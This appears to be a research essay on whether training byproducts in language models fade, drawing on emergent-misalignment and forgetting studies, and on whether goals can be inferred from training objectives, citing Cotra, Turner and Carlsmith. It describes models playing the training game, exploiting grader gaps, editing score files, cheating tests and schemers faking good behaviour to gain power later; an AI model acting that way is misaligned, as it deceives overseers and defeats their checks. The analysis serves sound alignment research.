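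If developers instead keep rewarding detail, using the trained model as the new base policy and the same strength of optimisation, detail rises to 94% and flattery to 76%. Flattery is still not rewarded, but rewarding detail keeps strengthening it because the two traits still occur together.

A second training signal can also take over, as the fine-tuning loss may have done for the creature words in GPT-5.5. But supervised fine-tuning can penalise a trait if its examples leave the trait out. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so if the examples end where the model used to add an offer of help, the offer becomes less likely. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in six equivalent ways. They then continued training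 on sequences that used only three of the six. At first the models used the other three about half the time, but soon they hardly used them at all. The pretraining loss had rewarded all six, so past reward did not protect the three that the later examples left out.

### Overlap with later gradients

In the two-parameter example, with gradients of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), rewarding behaviour 1 alone brought behaviour 1 to 1 and behaviour 2 to 0.6. The table shows what their values would be after different second steps.

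| Second step | Behaviour 1 (rewarded) | Behaviour 2 (byproduct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0.75) | 0 | 0.6 |

The step (0, −0.75) removes only the byproduct, as expected if byproducts fade sooner than rewarded behaviours. But (−1, 0) removes both behaviours, and (−1, 0.75) removes only the rewarded one. How a step changes a behaviour depends only on the step and the behaviour's gradient, not on why the behaviour arose.

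Past rewards are still useful evidence about later training steps. Developers often use similar rewards in successive stages of training, so a trait that raised the score once will probably raise it again. They may also notice an unwanted byproduct and penalise it. Both tendencies would make byproducts fade sooner on average, but neither helps with a byproduct that nobody has noticed or one closely tied to something developers still reward.

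A penalty on behaviour 2 alone would produce a step of (−0.36, −0.48) rather than the step of (0, −0.75). This would bring behaviour 2 to 0 but also lower behaviour 1 to 0.64, unless developers kept rewarding behaviour 1.

Differences in starting strength can also make a byproduct seem to fade faster than it does. A second step of (−0.5, 0) halves both behaviours, leaving behaviour 1 at 0.5 and behaviour 2 at 0.3. A test that detects behaviours only above 0.4 would then still detect the rewarded behaviour but miss the byproduct.

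A small step perpendicular to a behaviour's gradient leaves the behaviour unchanged, but real training is noisier. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' probabilities of naming particular animals shifted during fine-tuning on data generated without a preference for any of them. Some probabilities rose, some fell, and others spiked before returning towards their starting level. Animals that were more probable at the start fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. Part of this may be arithmetic, since a change in log odds that raises 10% to 15.5% raises 1% only to 1.6%. The shifts had no consistent direction, so they are not decay, though they can look like it in a single run. The paper recommends comparing any change with a run on data without the preference.

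### Reversing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a byproduct that disappeared quickly in one experiment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. Within 35 steps of four examples each, its rate of misaligned answers on 44 questions unrelated to the training task fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

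On a broader set of 179 questions, every kind of misaligned behaviour decreased, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The speed of the reversal therefore depends on the behaviour measured.

Wang's team also found that the model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had removed nearly all of the broad misalignment, which was a byproduct, but it left more of the insecure coding, which the first round of training had rewarded directly. This is the closest thing to direct support for the argument that byproducts fade sooner than rewarded dispositions.

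However, the health examples contained advice and no code, so they probably overlapped a lot with harmful answers to ordinary questions and only a little with programming habits. We would expect the same result from that difference alone, however the two behaviours arose. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that retraining in the original domain reverses the first fine-tuning more fully, while retraining in another domain mainly suppresses its spread. They also did not match the strength of the two behaviours before retraining.

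The speed of such reversals can depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, researchers trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Wang's team used different data and a different model, so answer length may not explain their result, but anyone measuring how fast a trait fades should check for such differences.

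### A byproduct tied to a trait that training still rewards

Wang's team also found a reason why broad misalignment might last as long as training on bad examples continues. They identified a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o's activations, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model lowered the loss on every set of incorrect advice they tested. If playing such a character helps a model predict bad advice, training on bad advice will keep strengthening the character, which also affects the model's answers to unrelated questions.

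Other training data can weaken this link. *Conditional misalignment* describes experiments in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The loss still rewarded insecure code, but the helpful answers discouraged misalignment in ordinary conversation. With a system prompt to format answers as a Python string, 25% of the answers were misaligned. The byproduct therefore survived in situations resembling the code examples, where the helpful answers had less influence.

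### Rewarded traits that fade quickly

Traits that training rewarded directly can also be fragile. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores dropped faster once the opposite training began. The decline then slowed. Ji's team calls the fast drop "rebound" because they interpret it as a return towards the pretrained model's behaviour.

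The drop was initially steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. This is consistent with models returning to their pretraining behaviour, but the later examples also pushed them directly towards it. The experiment therefore shows how a rewarded trait changes when later training opposes it, but doesn't test what happens when developers merely stop rewarding it.

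Part of the fast drop may follow from the loss itself, which pushes harder on words to which the model gives a low probability, as in the Spanish example. If a model trained on many positive reviews gives a negative word a probability of 1%, and a less thoroughly trained model gives it 40%, the push on the first model is about 1.65 times as strong. This would explain why the more thoroughly trained model changes faster at first, but not why, as Ji's team reports, it ends up with a lower score than the other. A follow-up study, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), found that examples with large gradients, which differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted, contribute disproportionately to the reversion.

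In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by another. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse, across three datasets and three Llama models. They conclude that undoing fine-tuning is easier than continuing it. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean the model had less to change.

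A theory based on data compression predicts that a little extra training harms a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. The model would therefore lose far more of its fit to a small set of alignment examples than to the huge pretraining corpus. The theory treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together, and it relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed. If the theory is roughly right, the amount of text behind a disposition matters more than whether anyone rewarded the disposition later. A byproduct that drew on a great deal of pretraining text could then outlast a trait that developers trained directly with a few thousand examples.

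An experiment by Tice and colleagues gives mixed evidence about how long the effects of pretraining text about AI last. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model pretrained with extra documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text. But the model pretrained with extra documents about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues link this to evidence that early exposure to an undesirable behaviour can make it easier to target in post-training. They also report that some other ways of adding such documents caused a lasting increase in misalignment.

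The pretraining loss had rewarded the model for predicting both kinds of document, but only the good examples had the expected effect after post-training. Post-training presumably pushed towards good behaviour, so it would have supported what the good examples taught and opposed what the other documents taught. This again suggests that overlap with later training explains the difference, although Tice's team did not measure gradients.

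### Masking and removal

A disposition can disappear from a model's answers while the network keeps most of what produced it. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a "wrapper", a small change on top of a capability that makes it seem to have changed. When they trained the fine-tuned models on a task that needed the hidden capability, it returned after only a few gradient steps.

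Luo and colleagues found that real removal can follow, but much later. Their models stopped writing the omitted expansions early in fine-tuning, but still treated an omitted expansion in the prompt as equivalent to the ones they used. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two losses also had different causes. Tripling the learning rate η made the models stop using the expansions about three times sooner, but they lost the ability to understand them about nine times sooner. A constant push moves a parameter by an amount proportional to η · t after t steps, whereas random pushes partly cancel and move it by about η · √t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a constant push and 1/η² for random pushes. The slower loss, that of understanding, fits the 1/η² pattern, which suggests that it came from accumulated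 noise.

A model trained on English and French text behaved similarly. After further training on English alone, it nearly stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that. Until then, it could recover French almost immediately if French text returned to the training data. Larger models that write code showed the same separation only in some cases.

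This noise is the nearest counterpart to the mutations that damage a cave fish's eyes. It would gradually weaken any trait that later training does not protect, whether the trait was once rewarded or was a byproduct. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls all parameters towards zero, can speed up this weakening, while a pull towards the pretrained parameters can delay or prevent it.

A byproduct that seems to have faded may therefore only be hidden. In another experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when a prompt asked for the Python format. That would be only about ten of 2,400 answers, though the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned ones. Hahm and colleagues warn that a link between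 two behaviours can stay hidden through many kinds of fine-tuning and appear only after a specific one.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked a trait through ten generations of models that transmitted it by subliminal learning. The share of answers expressing the trait fell from 55.6% in the first generation to 21.1% in the tenth, while a measure of the trait in the models' activations fell by only 0.11 to 0.18, on a scale where the original teacher's value is 1. The trait was a byproduct in every generation and still lasted through ten rounds of training. But each round passed on a signal that carried the trait, so the study does not show how long a byproduct would last without that signal. It also reports no directly trained trait for comparison.

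### The missing comparison

No study seems to have trained one trait directly, let another arise as a byproduct, matched their strength and then compared how fast they faded. Wang's experiment comes closest, but its two behaviours were different kinds of behaviour and also arose in different ways. A better experiment would compare the same behaviour in two models, one rewarded for it and one that acquired it as a byproduct.

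Hahm's rubber-duck character would suit this purpose. Researchers could take a model trained on the documents about the character and fine-tune one copy on the playful style alone, so that it began to discourage friendships as a byproduct. They could fine-tune a second copy directly on answers that discourage friendships, then choose checkpoints at which both copies do so in, say, half of their answers.

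Both copies would then go through the same further training, in several versions:

- **Unrelated examples** would show whether the advice fades when nothing opposes it.
- **Answers that encourage friendships** would show how it responds to direct opposition.
- **More examples of the playful style** would show whether rewarding the style maintains the advice.
- **Answers in a plain style** would show whether removing the style removes the advice too.

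To match the copies, researchers should compare the log probabilities of the advice on individual prompts as well as how often each copy gives it, because the habit might be stronger in one copy even if the rates are equal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment appeared only after a model had nearly finished learning the trained task, and that stopping early eliminated it while keeping an average of 93% of task performance. A byproduct may therefore be newer than the trait it came with, and could fade sooner for that reason. Researchers could control for this by varying how long each copy trains after it first starts to give the advice.

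Researchers would need several runs of each version, with examples of similar length, and control models that never acquired the habit. At the end they should test for hidden traces by using prompts that resemble the original training and measuring how quickly each copy relearns the advice.

Before and during the further training, they could also measure the overlap between the friendship advice and the new examples as the inner product of their gradients. If the advice fades at different rates in the two copies, differences in overlap may be enough to explain why. If the directly trained advice still lasts longer when the overlap is the same, direct reward makes a disposition more durable in some other way. The byproduct could also last longer, since Reddy and colleagues cite an argument that the broad solution in emergent misalignment is more stable than a narrow one.

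## Does inferring goals from training objectives repeat the adaptationist's mistake?

People often use a model's training history to work out what the model is trying to achieve. The inference has four steps:

1. Training rewarded outputs with some property X.
2. The model's present dispositions exist because they produced X.
3. The best explanation of those dispositions is that the model has the goal of producing X.
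4. So the model has that goal.

The remark "they trained it to please people, so it wants approval" infers a goal directly from a training objective, skipping the steps in between. Gould and Lewontin objected to a similar inference in biology, from a trait's usefulness to the claim that selection built it for that use. Inferring a goal requires a further step, because even a trait that selection built for some use need not involve a goal.

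### Comments in a program

Suppose developers train a coding model with a reward of 1 for a program that passes a set of tests and 0 for one that fails. Passing programs happen to contain more comments than failing ones, and the model writes more comments after training. Someone might conclude that the model aims to write readable code.

"Training rewarded outputs with property X" can mean selection of X or selection for X. Comments don't affect the test results, so training involved selection of comments but not selection for them. The argument's second step requires selection for a property, so the argument fails at that step. The step can also fail because a disposition was present before the reward-based stage, as deference to experts was, or because the training algorithm strengthened it regardless of the reward, as may have happened with random rewards.

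Suppose X is passing the tests. The first two steps are plausible, since the model has learned to read error messages and check unusual inputs, and both habits raise the score. A goal of passing tests would explain these habits, but training would have strengthened each of them separately even if no goal connected them. The goal adds to the explanation only if it predicts behaviour that the habits would not, such as a sensible response to an obstacle that never came up in training.

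*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the abilities that serve it, so changing the goal would redirect the same abilities. In a messy system, the apparent goal comes from a mix of impulses and rules of thumb, and there is no sharp line between the system's goals and its abilities. People seem to be somewhere in between. They can plan an unfamiliar task, but they also sometimes take a cookie from the jar without having decided to.

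Whether a model learns to reason explicitly about means and ends or to follow rules of thumb probably depends on its tasks. Carlsmith thinks that varied tasks favour explicit reasoning, while pressure to work quickly in a narrow range of situations favours rules of thumb. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although those instincts would be unreliable for trading cryptocurrency. The third step is therefore more plausible for an agent trained on long and varied projects than for a model trained to give short answers.

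Carlsmith also imagines a sceptic who refuses to go beyond the second step: "It's a policy. It gets high reward on the training distribution." He does not adopt this position, and for most of his report he assumes that the models in question have goals. But he lists confusion about goal-directedness among his top candidates for how discussions of AI alignment might be substantially misguided.

### Functions without goals

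The first two steps support a weaker conclusion. On a standard view in the philosophy of biology, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection kept it. Butlin, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, extends this view to learning, so that the function of a network's feature is the effect that caused training to preserve it. The habit of checking unusual inputs would then have the function of making programs pass, whether or not the model has any goal. The comments would have no function relative to this reward.

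Butlin requires more for a system to have goals. In his example, a system is trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learning agent. Even if the copy behaves exactly like the original, he counts only the original as an agent with goals, because only its training responded to the results of its actions.

This is a reasonable account of how a system's history can give it standards of success. But if the two systems behave alike in every situation, knowing which one has a goal in Butlin's sense cannot help predict what either will do. People who infer goals from training usually want such predictions, particularly for situations that training did not cover.

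### Whether a model would come to want reward

Often X is reward itself. The best-known argument that training could produce a model that deliberately pursues reward is Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks, largely with human feedback, until it can do scientific research by itself. She assumes that this training method is sufficient, that the company races to build the most powerful model it can, and that it takes only basic safety measures.

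The human raters in Cotra's scenario have some false beliefs and predictable biases. When a rater is wrong about something, an honest answer scores lower than one that agrees with the rater. A model that understands how its training works and chooses whatever will score best, a strategy Cotra calls "playing the training game", would therefore outscore a model that is always honest. The honest model could at best tie, and only if the training data contained no case in which the other model could recognize that a dishonest answer would score higher.

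Cotra separates two questions that the four-step inference treats as one. When she says that training gives Alex an incentive to play the training game, she means only that doing so would earn more reward. The other question is whether training would find this strategy, and she believes it would. She thinks it would be risky to bet that training powerful enough to produce such a capable model would still favour honesty when honesty predictably earns less.

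In the same year, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, try to obtain reward. *Two notions of a goal*, which discusses his claim, distinguishes the success metric that shapes an agent during learning from the target states the agent acts to bring about. If training stops before deployment, the agent keeps pursuing its target states, but the metric no longer changes it. Reward is a success metric by definition, but it takes investigation to determine whether it is also a target state.

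Turner argues from the update rule. If the model solved a problem by thinking about the problem, training strengthens that kind of thinking. The reward does not by itself add thoughts about reward, so a desire for reward can grow in this way only if the model already sometimes reasons about reward.

The covariance theorem adds the condition that a trait must covary with reward for training to make it more common. Suppose the coding model reasons about how the grader works in 1% of its attempts and thinks only about the program in the rest. If both kinds of attempt succeed half the time, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 1%. Now suppose the attempts in which the model considers the grader succeed 90% of the time because it exploits the grader's gaps. With k at ln 4, as in the example of detail and flattery, one round of training raises their share to about 1.5%. Further rounds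 keep raising it as long as the difference in success lasts.

Turner at first doubted that agents would have thoughts about reward early enough for training to build on them. He has since accepted that this doubt applies less to language models, whose pretraining data includes text about rewards and reward-seeking machines. That makes one part of Cotra's case stronger than it looked in 2022. The other part is that reasoning about the grader succeeds more often than just working on the task. Whether it does depends on the grader, and developers can measure it.

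Turner and others have also criticised reasoning from selection alone, without considering which behaviours training can reach. Suppose a flaw in the grader would give a huge reward to a model that took ten unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 10%. The model would produce the sequence by chance about once in ten billion attempts, so training would probably never strengthen it. So we cannot assume that training produces the model that would score highest.

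### Why "whatever is rewarded" always passes

Sober's counterfactual test seems to offer a quick argument that models want reward. If passing programs had earned nothing, training would not have strengthened them, and if failing programs had earned the reward, training would have strengthened those instead. So training seems to have selected for being rewarded, not for passing tests, which would make reward the model's real goal.

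Goode and Griffiths reduced this argument to absurdity with the polar bear's coat, which it would treat as selected for enhancing fitness rather than for warmth. The argument would favor "whatever is rewarded" over any other property in every training run. It also works for AlexNet if we substitute "whatever lowers the loss", and few people would conclude that an image classifier wants a low loss.

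By Bayes' theorem, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one of them, so a result that was certain in advance cannot be evidence. "Whatever is rewarded" is certain to pass the test whether the model pursues reward, pursues working programs, or has nothing but habits. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the model pursues reward should still think so afterwards.

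This objection does not apply to Cotra's argument, which concerns a different property. Saying that an output was rewarded only means that it succeeded in training, whereas reasoning about reward is part of how a model produces an output and can be described without mentioning whether the output succeeded. Such reasoning could raise the score, lower it or make no difference. Training can select for it, as in the example of the grader, but showing this requires comparing attempts with and without it.

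### Goals that earn the same reward

Even if a goal best explains the coding model's behaviour, it remains unclear which goal. The model might aim at programs that work, at programs that pass the tests, or at a high number in the developers' records. If the tests are good and nobody tampers with the records, these coincide throughout training, so a regression on the training data could not separate them, just as it could not separate detail from flattery when the two always occurred together. The data also could not distinguish a goal of passing tests from a goal of passing them whenever someone is likely to check.

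Carlsmith's main concern is an extreme case of this: a model he calls a "schemer", which performs well in training in order to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. If good performance is an effective way to gain power, a model with almost any ambitious long-term goal would have a reason to perform well. Its goal could have nothing to do with X, even though the model reliably produced X throughout training.

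Carlsmith's personal estimate is that there is about a 25% chance of substantial scheming in a model that has coherent goals, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and was trained by standard methods on long and varied tasks. He reasons partly that many different goals would motivate scheming, while the non-scheming goals that fit good performance are more specific.

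The number of possible goals is by itself weak evidence of which goal a model will have, since training does not pick among them at random. Carlsmith warns that counting possible goals can lead people to overlook how strongly training selects. Before a model understands that it is in training, training selects against a long-term goal that leads the model to sacrifice reward. Afterwards, a schemer has to work out whether good behaviour still serves its plan, and the extra effort may lower its score.

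Messy goal-directedness could also put schemers at a disadvantage. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply to work on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and plans to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred loves doing the job efficiently. Fred will probably be the better worker, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him gentler with the cages. If a model's values and abilities mix in a similar way, a schemer might perform worse than a model interested in the task. But many people do excellent work only for the money, and Carlsmith leaves the question open.

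### The gap between the target and the result

These objections apply equally to the reassuring argument that a model wants to help because developers trained it to be helpful. People who make this argument infer a goal from the training process, as do those who argue that a model wants reward because developers trained it with rewards. If helpful answers scored well because they were helpful, training selected for helpfulness, but it might have produced a collection of habits or a desire for approval.

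Cotra expects Alex to seek control whether or not it wants reward, because humans who can retrain it at will are an obstacle to most things it might want. She finds it quite plausible that Alex would end up with several motives that have only a tangled connection to its training, just as evolution selected humans for genetic fitness and they came to want sex, companionship, money and prestige. She allows that Alex could develop a wish to help people, but its good behaviour in training would be little evidence of that wish, because many other goals would produce the same behaviour.

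In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) treat the gap between what developers train for and what they get as a reason for alarm. They predict that AI systems will have "weird, strange, alien preferences" and will pursue them to the point of human extinction. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they regard losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

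This argument does not repeat the adaptationist's mistake, because in it the training target does not determine the goal. But showing that a model's goals may differ from the target does not show that they will be strong or alien. The byproducts described in earlier sections include goblin metaphors, which are harmless, and a habit of writing "our ancestors", which is the opposite of alien. Some byproducts are worse, but even the models with emergent misalignment behaved much like villains in human writing.

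A byproduct of training can itself be a goal. If training on one kind of task happened to leave a model with an ambition that no reward had favoured, developers who looked only at the rewards would miss it. A harmless training objective therefore does not rule out a dangerous goal. This is a good reason to examine what a model pursues, but predicting the result requires further evidence, whether the prediction is that the model will cause human extinction or that it will be a helpful assistant.

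### Predicting errors from the objective

Reasoning from training objectives is best defended as a way to find hypotheses, which Godfrey-Smith called methodological adaptationism. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning in *Embers of autoregression* to predict where language models would fail. They call their method teleological and compare it to adaptationist explanation in biology. They also acknowledge that such explanations can mislead and do not expect them to cover every property of a model.

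They analyzed the training task (predicting the next word), the training data (internet text), and the limits of a neural network. From these they predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is ordinary or odd.

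They tested five models on 11 tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy in the more probable case | Accuracy in the less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a message in a cipher | Message to encode | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

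Bayes' theorem suggests why the answer's probability matters. Suppose the network's imperfect reading of the letters favours the correct message over a similar but wrong one by 10 to 1. If the wrong message is 100 times as common in ordinary text, the combined odds favour the wrong message by 10 to 1. A network that read the letters perfectly would get the right answer however rare the correct message was.

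The frequency of a task also matters. McCoy and colleagues point out that a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, commonly used online to hide spoilers and punchlines, appears in internet text more than 100 times as often as one that shifts each letter 12 places. The two ciphers are equally complicated, but GPT-4 handled the common one well and the rare one poorly. Someone considering only what people find difficult would have had no reason to compare them.

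McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and claimed only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do them. They also left out the later training stages, reasoning that next-word prediction takes up most of training. That was a fair starting point for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, but the percentages should not be taken as a guide to current models, many of which have had far more reinforcement learning.

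The same method leads to a different prediction for a model trained to reason with verifiable rewards. The program that checks its answers gives full marks to a correct decoding whether the message is common or unusual, so this training should narrow the gap in accuracy between the two. The gap should stay widest on tasks unlike those in training. A fair test would compare the same model before and after this training and let both versions write out their working, since decoding letter by letter reduces guessing.

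### What the errors reveal

The success of these predictions is good evidence that next-word prediction shaped GPT-4's dispositions. It might also seem to show that GPT-4 had a goal of predicting text that interfered with doing what the user asked.

But the goal of predicting internet text is not enough to explain the errors. When such text contains a coded message and its solution, the solution is usually correct, so a system that aimed to predict the text, and was good at it, would decode even odd messages correctly. The explanation also needs the network's limits and the frequencies in its training data. The errors show that GPT-4 favoured familiar text when its reading of the letters was uncertain, and it could have this disposition without having a goal.

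The errors are not evidence against goals either. A person trying hard to decode a message may also read an expected word into it, as proofreaders do when they miss a misprint. How the system handles its errors could be evidence for a goal. If a model checked its decoding against the cipher, found a mismatch and tried another method, a bias towards familiar text alone would not explain its behaviour.

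McCoy and colleagues can accept all of this, because they use "goal" to mean the task that training sets. They predict behaviour from the objective and then test the prediction, so they don't need the third or fourth step.

### When the inference is sound

Inferring a goal from a training objective repeats the adaptationist's mistake when the objective is the only evidence, but the inference can be sound when each step has its own evidence.

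| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded outputs with X | The reward signal and a sample of outputs from training |
| The dispositions exist because they produced X | Tests of whether X raised the score, and comparisons with the base policy |
| A goal explains them best | New obstacles for which a goal and a set of habits predict different behaviour |
| The goal is X | Situations that separate X from whatever coincided with it in training |

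AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. Carlsmith notes that its play adapts to a range of circumstances in ways that reliably lead to winning, though it is brittle in others. It seems reasonable to say that AlphaStar has a goal of winning within the kinds of game it can handle. This evidence doesn't suggest that it would try to win by means outside the game.

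For the coding model, one could construct situations in which the possible goals lead to different actions.

| Situation | Goal of working programs | Goal of passing the tests | Goal of a high recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test wrongly rejects correct programs | Keeps the program correct | Alters the program to satisfy the test | Alters the program to satisfy the test |
| The developers announce that this task will not be scored | Does the task | Does the task | Has no reason to do the task |
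| The model can edit the file that records its score | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone | Edits the file |

The predictions assume that the model has only one of these goals and understands the situation. A habit could also produce any single entry in the table. For instance, a model might leave the file alone because it has learned never to edit files that the user did not mention. Evidence for a goal would come from many varied situations in which the model's different actions led to the same result.

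The first row also shows how easy it is to read too much into cheating. Suppose a model writes a program that just prints the results the tests expect. That is evidence against a goal of writing working programs. But it fits a goal of passing the tests and a desire for a high score equally well, and it could also be a habit that was rewarded during training. Only the second and third rows distinguish the goal of passing the tests from the desire for a high score.

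A schemer that recognised these tests could defeat all of them by acting as though it wanted working programs. Carlsmith considers this one of the main reasons to take scheming seriously. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model is better at recognising tests. For a model that is good at recognising them, the last two steps would also need evidence from inside the network, such as whether it represents the score while it works and whether removing that representation changes what it does.
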